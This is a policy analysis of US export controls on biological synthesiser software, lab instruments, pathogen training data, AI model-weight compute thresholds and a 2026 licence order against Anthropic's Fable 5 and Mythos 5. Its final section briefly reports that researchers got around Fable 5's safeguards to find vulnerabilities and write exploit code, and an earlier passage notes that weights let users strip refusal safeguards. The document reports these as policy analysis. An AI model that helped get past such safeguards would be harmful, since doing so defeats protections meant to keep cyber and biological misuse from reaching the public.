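A nucleic acid synthesiser builds strands of DNA or RNA from chemical ingredients, and an assembler joins short strands into longer ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security already controlled some of these machines under paragraph j of ECCN 2B352, and its *Expansion of Controls on Certain Biological Equipment "Software"* (2021) extended the controls to their software. ECCN 2D352 covers software that is "designed for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers controlled by 2B352.j" and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

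BIS wanted to close a gap in its controls on physical material. Under 1C353, a company may need a licence to ship the genes of a listed virus abroad. But a buyer who has a synthesiser, the right software and the virus's sequence can make the genes without importing them. One respondent to BIS's proposal feared that automated benchtop machines would let unskilled people make DNA for a weapon. The respondent added that the machines could have built-in screening for dangerous sequences, but that people with easy access to the software might find ways around it.

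A stand-alone design model almost certainly falls outside 2D352. Suppose a company sells a downloadable genome model that writes DNA sequences on request. The company did not design it for a listed synthesiser. The model produces text, which the user can send to a DNA supplier, load into any machine or study on a screen. It also only designs sequences, while the entry requires software that can both design and build. A protein-design tool is even further from the entry, because someone must translate its amino-acid sequences into DNA before a synthesiser can use them.

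If a manufacturer built a biological AI model into the program that runs its synthesiser, a user might be able to describe a gene and have the machine design and make it. 2D352 would probably cover that program, because it is designed for a listed machine and can both design and build genes. The same model would probably fall outside the entry if its developer supplied it separately for general use. Similarly, if an AI agent ran a synthesiser through a purpose-built connector, 2D352 might cover the connector, but it would not cover the chatbot behind the agent.

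The words "capable of" would matter most if BIS wrote a similar entry for models. A respondent objected that an exporter might not know everything its product could do, especially if the product was designed for another purpose. This is a serious problem for AI developers, who often learn what a model can do only by testing it. BIS kept the wording, arguing that an entry limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be "far too narrow" and would leave out software that weapon-makers could exploit.

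The link to a listed machine limits this broad wording in 2D352. If BIS removed the link and controlled any software that could design functional genetic elements, the entry would cover genome models, but also many ordinary programs that biologists use to plan experiments. BIS would then need another limit, such as a list of pathogens that the model can redesign or a score on a laboratory test, and someone would have to test models to see which ones exceeded it.

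BIS also extended ECCN 2E001 to technology for developing the software. *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, suggests that such technology could include proprietary algorithms or design specifications. A company building a model into synthesiser software might therefore need a licence to share its unpublished methods with a foreign engineer, even before it has a product to sell.

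BIS receives few cases under the entry. Exporters generally need no licence to send the software to members of the Australia Group. BIS expected the rule to produce about 15 extra applications, costing exporters $230 in total.

### The section 1758 process

2D352 came out of section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which requires the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and requires Commerce to then control them. Curtin and colleagues explain that the agencies use public and classified information, including from a technical advisory committee and the committee that reviews foreign investment. The agencies must also consider, among other factors, whether other countries are developing the technology.

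The section requires BIS to notify the public and invite comment, and requires the State Department to propose the control to the relevant international group. BIS published its proposal for the synthesiser software in November 2020. The Australia Group discussed the software in May 2021 and, according to BIS's *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands Controls on Exports of Software* (2021), finalised its decision on 6 August. The US rule took effect on 5 October, eleven months after the proposal.

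Four respondents commented. One argued that section 1758 refers only to "technology", which the EAR define as information, so BIS could not use it to control software. BIS replied that "technologies" in that section also includes software and physical goods. On that reading, BIS could use section 1758 to list model weights whether they count as technology or as software. It would still have to show that the models were essential to national security.

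Another respondent worried that the rule would damage research with allies. BIS answered that most allies belonged to the Australia Group, so they would generally not need a licence. A third respondent claimed that the State Department's munitions rules already covered the software. BIS rejected this claim because the software has civilian uses.

By early 2025, BIS counted 47 controls under section 1758. It had agreed 46 of them with other governments, and the only unilateral one had expired in January 2023. Chemical and biological weapons accounted for 31 of the 47, but 24 of those 31 covered chemicals used to make chemical weapons, so BIS had less experience with biotechnology than the total suggests. The other seven covered four marine toxins, single-use chambers for growing organisms, peptide synthesisers and the software in 2D352. BIS had therefore used section 1758 for biological software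 only once, and that software was for a machine it already controlled.

### Instruments that produce training data

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach in *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), which created 3A069 and a companion entry, 3E069. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration.

3A069 covers two kinds of instrument:

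- Flow cytometers, which measure several features of individual cells, and cell sorters, which separate the cells. The entry covers models with at least 26 detectors or channels, and those specially designed for spectral analysis, a method that measures a wide range of the light coming from each cell.
- Liquid chromatography mass spectrometers specially designed for top-down proteomics. These separate the molecules in a sample and weigh them, and in top-down work scientists analyse whole proteins without first cutting them into pieces.

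The entry excludes instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices. 3E069 covers technology for developing or producing the instruments. Previously, all these instruments came under 3A999, which required a licence for only a few destinations, such as North Korea, Iraq and Pakistan.

Under the new rule, exporters need no licence to send the instruments to Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies. They need one for all other destinations unless a licence exception applies, and one exception covers many of these destinations. BIS applies a presumption of denial to countries in both Country Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia, as well as to Macau and Country Group E, which includes Iran and North Korea. It reviews other applications case by case, considering whether the instrument would contribute significantly to a country's military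 potential.

BIS said it chose these instruments because they produce detailed biological data suitable for developing "AI and biological design tools". It feared that some countries would train AI on such data for military purposes, such as human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology and "possibly biological weapons". BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) adds that analysts can search these datasets for patterns in how molecules, cells and organisms work.

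### Controlling data at its source

There is a good practical argument for controlling instruments instead of models. A developer can put a model's weights online in minutes, but a mass spectrometer is large, and its manufacturer sells it to a known customer and ships it through customs. BIS also required exporters to file electronic records for every 3A069 instrument going to a country in Group D, so it can see where the instruments go. A country that can't produce enough good data may struggle to train a good model, even with plenty of chips and programmers.

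BIS also does not have to judge what any model can do. An exporter can find the number of detectors in a cytometer on its data sheet, whereas testing whether a model can design a dangerous protein may take weeks.

BIS's rule can slow the production of new data, but it does nothing about data in public databases or instruments that foreign laboratories already own. 3A069 also omits some of the most relevant instruments, including the DNA sequencers that supply data for genome models such as Evo 2. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the listed instruments critical for producing data to train AI systems that design biological products, but BIS doesn't name a model built with such data in either its rule or its press release.

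Neither entry covers the data that a cytometer produces. 3E069 covers information about how to develop or produce the instrument. An American laboratory that could not send its cytometer to China could therefore email the instrument's measurements there without a licence under either entry.

The instruments also have many harmless uses. In its *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), the US-China Business Council listed cancer research, drug development and single-cell analysis. The council, which represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, asked BIS for a licence exception for hospitals and medical researchers. It also wanted BIS to clarify that 3E069 does not cover repairs and upgrades.

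The council objected mainly that Chinese customers could buy similar instruments elsewhere. It reported that one Chinese company advertised a spectral cytometer with 64 channels and another advertised one with 38, both well above BIS's threshold of 26. It also said that American mass spectrometry companies face rivals that manufacture in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union and do not need licences under the rule. The council asked BIS to suspend the rule, indefinitely or for at least 60 days, and to limit it to instruments that only American companies could supply.

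The council represents companies that lose sales under the rule, and it did not name the Chinese manufacturers. The number of channels is also a weak guide to the quality of the data. The council cited a survey in which 43 per cent of its members said US export controls had affected them, and 48 per cent of those said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors. But the survey asked about export controls in general, so its results don't isolate the effect of this rule. The point about Chinese cytometers still matters, because the rule cannot keep data from a Chinese laboratory that can buy an equivalent instrument at home.

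BIS does not appear to have published a final version of the rule by late 2026, so the interim rule probably remains in force. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Lab Equipment Final Rule to OMB* (2025) reported that a final version went to the White House for review in September 2025. The final version's title mentions software, which the interim rule does not cover, so BIS may have planned to add programs for the instruments. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025), the White House approved the final version on 11 December, and publication was expected the following week.

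### Weapons controls and military controls

BIS wrote 2D352 to keep biological weapons from spreading, and 3A069 mainly to limit the military use of biotechnology by rival countries. For AI models, 2D352 is the better precedent if the worry is that a small group might use one to make a pathogen. An entry like 3A069 could cover a model that is useless for making weapons, such as one that helps design stronger materials for aircraft. It could also fail to prevent misuse, since it would let the model go freely to allied countries, where a malicious user might get it.

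The two entries also show how much freedom BIS has in making a listing. Before listing 2D352, it asked for comments and waited for the Australia Group to agree. It listed 3A069 without doing either, relying on its general powers under the 2018 Act. It invited comments only after the rule had taken effect, since the Act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public beforehand. The 2025 rule does not mention section 1758, and BIS's tally of 47 leaves out 3A069. BIS could probably list a type of biological model the same way, without warning developers or persuading allies.

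Acting alone is faster, but it has drawbacks. Companies in other countries can keep selling a product that BIS controls unilaterally, as the business council complained. It can also create much more licensing work. BIS expected 3A069 and 3E069 to add about 1,170 licences a year, compared with about 15 applications for 2D352. A broad unilateral entry for biological models could produce a similar number, and each application might require more expertise to review than one for a cytometer.

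### From instruments to datasets

If training data are important enough to justify controls on instruments, BIS might also control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting some newly created pathogen data, though not through export controls. It reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

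The case for the proposal is based on experiments in which developers left viruses out of training data. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and the model then predicted poorly how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. When some of the people who made the proposal trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses, it became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape the immune system.

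These experiments show that viral data improve a model's predictions about viruses, but not that the improved model could design a working virus, which is much harder. The proposal acknowledges that the link between data and dangerous abilities needs more testing. It also notes that some models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will grow, without the laboratory measurements that the proposal restricts most tightly. If future models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, the scheme would need revision.

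The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
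| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause harm and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening beforehand, in a secure computing environment |

In a secure computing environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. If they train a model on highly hazardous data, the environment should stop them from taking out the raw weights. This would control models as well as data, and it would apply equally to Americans and foreigners. The authors argue that restricting the data could also make it safer to publish models openly, since people who downloaded a model would find it harder to add the missing abilities.

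The proposal gives BIS no role. It calls for Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and committees would check the classifications within a guaranteed time. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress did not act, the National Institutes of Health could write the first version of the rules, though the proposal favors rules that bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

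A BIS export control could not restrict data as the proposed Board would, because Americans could still share the data freely with each other. Most academic data would also be exempt under the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, whereas the Board would restrict data before anyone published them. The proposal does not cover existing data, so neither approach would remove what is already online.

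However, the two approaches could work together. If the Board required scientists to keep some data in a secure environment, the data would stay unpublished, and the scientists might lose the fundamental research exclusion. Export controls could then apply to some of the data. The controls might help stop a company from selling a private collection of virus measurements to a laboratory in China, but they might also require a Chinese scientist at an American university to have an export licence as well as the Board's approval.

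Even then, the pathogen entries would cover only some of the data. Unpublished measurements that show how to alter a listed virus may already be technology under 1E001. But BDL-1 includes sequences from viruses that infect all kinds of animals and plants, and many of those viruses are not on BIS's list. A large collection of their sequences might be valuable for training a model without showing how to make a listed pathogen. If the collection is not technology under the EAR, BIS could not control it merely because it is useful for AI.

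BIS could avoid this problem by first listing a type of biological model. It could then control the technology for developing that model, just as 2E001 covers technology for developing synthesiser software. Training data might qualify as "required" technology if they gave the model the ability for which it was listed. The Evo 2 experiments suggest that BIS could test this by comparing a model's performance with and without the data. But no entry on the control list currently names a biological model, so training data cannot yet qualify on this basis.

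## The 2025 control on AI model weights and its compute threshold

In January 2025, BIS put AI model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. No known biological AI model came near the threshold, but BIS gave biological weapons as one of its reasons for the control. Anyone writing an entry for biological models would also have to decide whether to define them by the computing used in training, as ECCN 4E091 did, or by what they can do.

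### From publication to repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips, and 4E091 was a small part of it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Days before that deadline, under a new administration, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the under secretary in charge of the bureau told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

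The department argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and burdened companies. The complaints in ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* were about chips, and none of the critics quoted there mentioned model weights. Foreign governments disliked the way the rule sorted countries into tiers, and chipmakers such as Nvidia feared customers would turn to China.

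The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by not complying. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the department's press release itself counted as a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed 4E091 in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and also restricts remote access to advanced chips. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* describes the change as formalising the decision of May 2025. Holland & Knight note that BIS also removed a companion provision that had extended 4E091 to some models trained abroad with US technology.

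It is hard to draw lessons about controlling weights from this history. BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how well exporters could apply the threshold or how officials would have handled an application.

### What the entry covered

BIS counted operations from both the original training and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data, toward the compute threshold. The "E" in 4E091 means that BIS listed weights as technology, although the rule's introduction describes AI models as software programs. This listing gives only weak support for treating weights as technology elsewhere on the list, including under the pathogen entry 1E001, because BIS named weights in 4E091 and so did not have to show that they met the general definition of technology.

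Exporters needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and denial for everywhere else. A licence exception let companies headquartered in those allies receive the weights without applying, if they took specified security measures. They could also keep the weights in most other countries, but not in China.

A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies did not need a licence under 4E091 to share weights with its own foreign employees. A Chinese engineer at an American company could therefore have worked with weights that the company could not send to China. BIS also placed no new restrictions on customers abroad who used a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

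The entry did not cover published weights. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups could use open models to study safety, and small companies could use them to build products that require expertise the large developers lack.

BIS also excluded closed models that were weaker than the best open one, because anyone who wanted to misuse AI could download the open model instead. The exclusion depended on an estimate of how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. If the estimate were 3 × 10²⁶, the control would not apply to any closed model trained with fewer operations. The threshold would therefore in effect rise as open models improved.

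This exclusion would have worked badly for biology. BIS planned to compare models on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which presumably meant general tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. If a new open chatbot had raised the threshold to 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed genome model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt, even if no open model could design genomes nearly as well.

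If a developer fine-tuned a closed model, the extra operations counted toward the model's total. The entry did not cover a model built from published weights unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the number estimated to be needed to match the best open model. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry gives 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is a quarter of 10²⁶.

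BIS also tried to stop developers from staying under the threshold by training a small model on a large model's outputs. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. A small protein model could therefore have exceeded the threshold if it had been trained largely on unpublished sequences generated by a very large model with unpublished weights.

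### Biological weapons in BIS's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. It wrote that such a model could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice they would need to make a weapon cheaply. The example mixes two kinds of system, because a model trained on biological sequences usually returns more sequences, while protocols and troubleshooting advice come from chatbots.

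BIS's case for controlling weights, rather than use over the internet, was also mainly about chatbots. Developers build in safeguards so that a chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons, and BIS argued that someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. A genome model cannot refuse requests, so it has no such safeguard to remove. Access to the weights still matters for biological models, because a user who has them can fine-tune the model on data that the developer left out.

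The formal reasons for control in 4E091 were regional stability and anti-terrorism, not chemical and biological weapons. BIS wrote that it would examine applications to make sure that the recipient could keep the weights secure and was unlikely to pass them on. Officials could have done this without learning what a model could do in biology.

### Estimating training compute

BIS used the simplest neural network, a single layer with N parameters (individual weights), to explain how to count operations. For each item of training data, the network makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The training program then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes another 4N. Each item therefore takes 6N operations, and a dataset of D items takes 6ND.

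Researchers use the same formula to estimate the compute behind much larger models. For a genome model such as Evo 2, each item is a token, which is one DNA letter. The full version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The original Evo is much smaller, with about 7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

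6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations

Both fall far below 10²⁶, but the US government had already used a lower threshold for biological models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for AI models in general and 10²³ for those trained primarily on biological sequence data. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, but they did not need a licence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

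| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Against 10²³ | Against 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | About 8 times below | About 8,000 times below |
| Evo 2, small version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | On the line | About 1,000 times below |
| Evo 2, full version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | About 22 times above | About 45 times below |

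The 6ND formula is only an approximation. Evo 2 has a more complicated structure than BIS's single layer, and training on very long sequences adds operations that the formula leaves out. The error doesn't matter for the full version, which is far from both thresholds. For the small version, it could affect whether the developer had to report, as could rounding the number of parameters up to 7 billion.

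### What each threshold catches and misses

BIS intended the 10²⁶ threshold to cover the most advanced general models. It accepted that weaker models already had worrying abilities, but thought that controlling them would be pointless because their weights were stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. If the main biological danger is a chatbot that coaches a novice, the threshold at least targets the right kind of system.

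The compute threshold is too high to cover any biological model. To reach 10²⁶ operations, Evo 2's developers would have needed about 45 times as much computing, for instance by making the model nearly seven times larger and training it on nearly seven times as much DNA. The allowance for fine-tuning published weights was alone about 11 times the compute used to train Evo 2. BIS's argument about foreign alternatives also applies differently to biological models. The most advanced ones are far smaller than the most advanced chatbots, so BIS cannot use a threshold set at the frontier of general AI to identify which genome models are ahead of their foreign rivals.

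The 10²³ threshold covers the full version of Evo 2 and the largest version of ESM3, which took about 10²⁴ operations to train, according to its developers. It does not cover the original Evo, even though researchers used both Evo and Evo 2 to write phage genomes, and it almost certainly does not cover models that take as little compute to train as RoseTTAFold. The phrase "primarily biological sequence data" creates further gaps. A chatbot trained on a great deal of biology but even more ordinary text would not qualify, and a tool trained mainly on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins might not either.

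Neither threshold depends on whether the training data are dangerous. A very large model of crop genomes would exceed 10²³ but might be useless to anyone making a weapon. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on a small collection of human-infecting viruses, which were left out of its original training, might barely change the compute total.

Mistakes of this kind matter less for a reporting duty than for a licence. If the crop model exceeds a reporting threshold, its developer has to fill in some forms, but exceeding an export threshold may prevent the developer from working with a laboratory abroad for months. The 10²³ threshold was originally set for reporting, and it is therefore easier to defend for that purpose than for an export control.

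Compute still has advantages as a threshold. BIS observed that developers of advanced models decide how much compute to use before training starts, so a company can know months in advance that its model will need a licence. The company can calculate the total from its own records, without testing anyone on a dangerous task. An official can check the calculation without expertise in biology, which matters for an agency with few biologists. Compute is also a fair guide to performance among models with the same design. BIS relied on this relationship, and it is probably useful for comparing one version of Evo 2 with another.

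The relationship between compute and capability is much weaker across different designs, and biological models vary a great deal in design. A structure predictor and a genome model may use the same compute but be good at completely different things. Better training methods also let developers get the same performance from fewer operations, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

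### What a capability criterion would have to specify

An entry based on capability would cover models that can do something dangerous, however much computing was used to train them. It could cover a small model that reliably redesigns toxins and leave out a huge one limited to wheat. Such an entry would match biosecurity researchers' concerns much more closely, but it is harder to write.

BIS would first have to name a task. An entry for models that "lower barriers to biological weapons" would be too vague, because a developer could not tell whether its model did so. A more precise task might be rewriting a listed toxin so that it still works but DNA suppliers' screening software does not detect it. Another might be predicting which mutations would help a listed virus escape the immune system.

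BIS would also have to decide how much better than older tools a model must be for the entry to cover it. Those tools can already predict the effects of some mutations, so without this comparison BIS might control a model that gives foreign users nothing new.

The choice of test conditions could matter even more than the pass mark. Evo 2 might do badly on tasks involving human viruses if testers examined it as released, but it would do better if they could fine-tune it first. Testing only the released version would miss abilities that a user could easily add. Allowing fine-tuning would bring many general models under the control, since a skilled team can probably teach most of them something about viruses. BIS would have to limit the extra data, computing and expert help that testers could use, and say whether they could connect the model to a chatbot agent.

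BIS would then need to decide what counts as success. Computer tests are quick, but many promising designs fail in the laboratory. Testers could use harmless stand-ins, such as ordinary enzymes or phages, because it would be irresponsible to make a more dangerous virus just to test a design. But success with a phage is only weak evidence that the model could design a virus that infects humans.

BIS could not do most of this work itself. CAISI is the obvious candidate to run the tests, perhaps with the Energy Department's laboratories, which have more experience with dangerous materials. 4E091 took a step in this direction by letting exporters rely on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's former name) on whether a model was weaker than the best open model. But those opinions would have concerned general benchmarks, and tests of dangerous biology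 need different specialists, some of them foreign. The testers might also need licences to share the results. Accredited outside evaluators, which Hopkins and colleagues propose using, would add capacity, but someone would still have to check them.

Developers would also need to know in advance whether the entry covered them. A company knows its compute budget before training, but it may not know what its model can do until afterwards. A respondent made a similar complaint about the words "capable of" in the synthesiser entry 2D352.

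BIS could publish the test so that developers could run it themselves, but a detailed test of dangerous abilities might help someone trying to build a dangerous model, and a developer could adjust its model to fall just short of the pass mark. If BIS kept the test secret, companies would have to submit their models to find out how they scored. A workable compromise might be to publish the task and the pass mark but keep the questions secret. BIS could also promise a ruling by a fixed date and agree that a cleared model would stay cleared until the developer retrained it.

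### A functional definition

BIS has controlled one type of AI software without using compute or test scores. In January 2020 it added software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, to its 0Y521 series, a temporary class for items that BIS wants to control before it has a permanent entry for them. A listing lasts a year, and BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed a matching control to other countries.

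The geospatial entry described what the software was built to do. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse such images. The software had to do four things:

- let a user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface
- adjust the examples to a standard size, colour and rotation
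- train the network to detect the object
- use the trained network to find the object in other images.

Exporters needed a licence to send the software anywhere except Canada. A company could check its product against the four functions by reading its own manual, without measuring how accurately the software found vehicles.

The entry's precision also made it easy to avoid. A product fell outside it if it lacked the graphical interface or used a different type of neural network, even one that was better at finding vehicles. BIS extended the entry twice but let it expire in January 2023 without a permanent replacement. It was the only unilateral control among the 47 that BIS later counted under section 1758.

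BIS could write a similar definition for biology, which might cover software "specially designed" to predict which changes to a virus in 1C351 would help it escape immunity. Both compute thresholds would miss a small model that a laboratory had tuned for that purpose on unpublished Ebola data, but this definition would clearly cover it. It would also remove the doubt about whether 1E001 covers such a model. Vaccine developers use these predictions too, so BIS would need to consider exceptions for them.

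The functional definition would not cover Evo 2, because its developers built it to model genomes of every kind. Developers of a general model do not design its abilities one by one, and it may acquire a worrying ability that nobody planned. A functional definition therefore works best for specialised tools, and it could encourage developers to describe their products as more general than they are.

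### Combining the approaches

4E091 already combined compute with capability to a small extent. It controlled models based on their compute, but could exclude a model based on a comparison with the best open model. If BIS used that method for biology, it would need to compare closed biological models with open ones, not with chatbots. Even then, the exclusion might leave little to control, because most of the leading biological tools that analysts have classed as potentially dangerous are fully open.

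A more promising combination would use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need a licence. With the threshold at 10²³ operations, the developers of the full Evo 2 would know before training that they would have to test it. If it did poorly on the tasks that BIS cared about, they could export it without a licence. Developers of small tools would usually not have to test them, and CAISI could concentrate its few specialists on a handful of large models.

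The European Union's AI Act does something similar for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can dispute this. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A power like this helps deal with a small model that is unexpectedly capable, though it gives the model's developer less certainty.

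A compute filter would still miss small models tuned on dangerous data. BIS could reduce this problem by also requiring a test for models of any size that were specially designed for work on listed pathogens or trained on certain restricted data. The restricted data could be the top two Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposed. Developers know which datasets they used, so the data condition would be almost as predictable as a compute threshold. It would work only if someone had classified the data, and it would not stop users from fine-tuning a model after export.

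These combinations are more complicated than a single number, and each new condition gives companies and BIS something else to disagree about. They also depend on export law, so BIS can demand a test result from a developer that wants to send weights abroad, but a developer that shares them only with Americans never has to apply for a license. The reporting duty in the 2023 order covered developers whether or not they exported anything, because it rested on the Defense Production Act.

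## The June 2026 licence order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government for the first time enforced export controls against an AI model already in use. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rather than relying on the control list, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department's concern was cyberattacks, not biology. But BIS can send similar letters about biological weapons, so the episode suggests how it might treat a biological model.

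### Three letters in eighteen days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release. According to S&P Global (2026), developers could give the government access up to 30 days early and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to use a model first. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

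Anthropic released its two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a week later. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it had safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology.

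At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports a deadline of 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

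Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, and allowed foreign employees of Anthropic and those organisations to use it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of approved organisations at more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

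The third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that he also cited promises from Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it kept Mythos 5 limited to approved organisations and continued to consult the government about who else could have it.

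### What Commerce and Anthropic said

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein reports the government's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who claimed that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

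Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

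Anthropic's tests are specific enough for others to check, but the company had a large financial interest in the outcome. The government published no analysis, although the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that one existed. Both sides could be partly right, since a bypass that reveals nothing new may still show a flaw in the safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see what finding about the old safeguards justified the order.

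Members of Congress from both parties asked about the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same ability, what evidence the department had, what would lead it to lift the requirement and who would decide. At a House hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. According to S&P Global, Kessler told another member that is-informed letters do not necessarily get the interagency review that licence applications do.

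### The two legal grounds

An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement immediately, without publishing a rule. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review gives the example of Nvidia, which received one about its H20 chip in April 2025 and took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of that letter is Nvidia's securities filing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the chip letters typically concern particular buyers, so the Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth.

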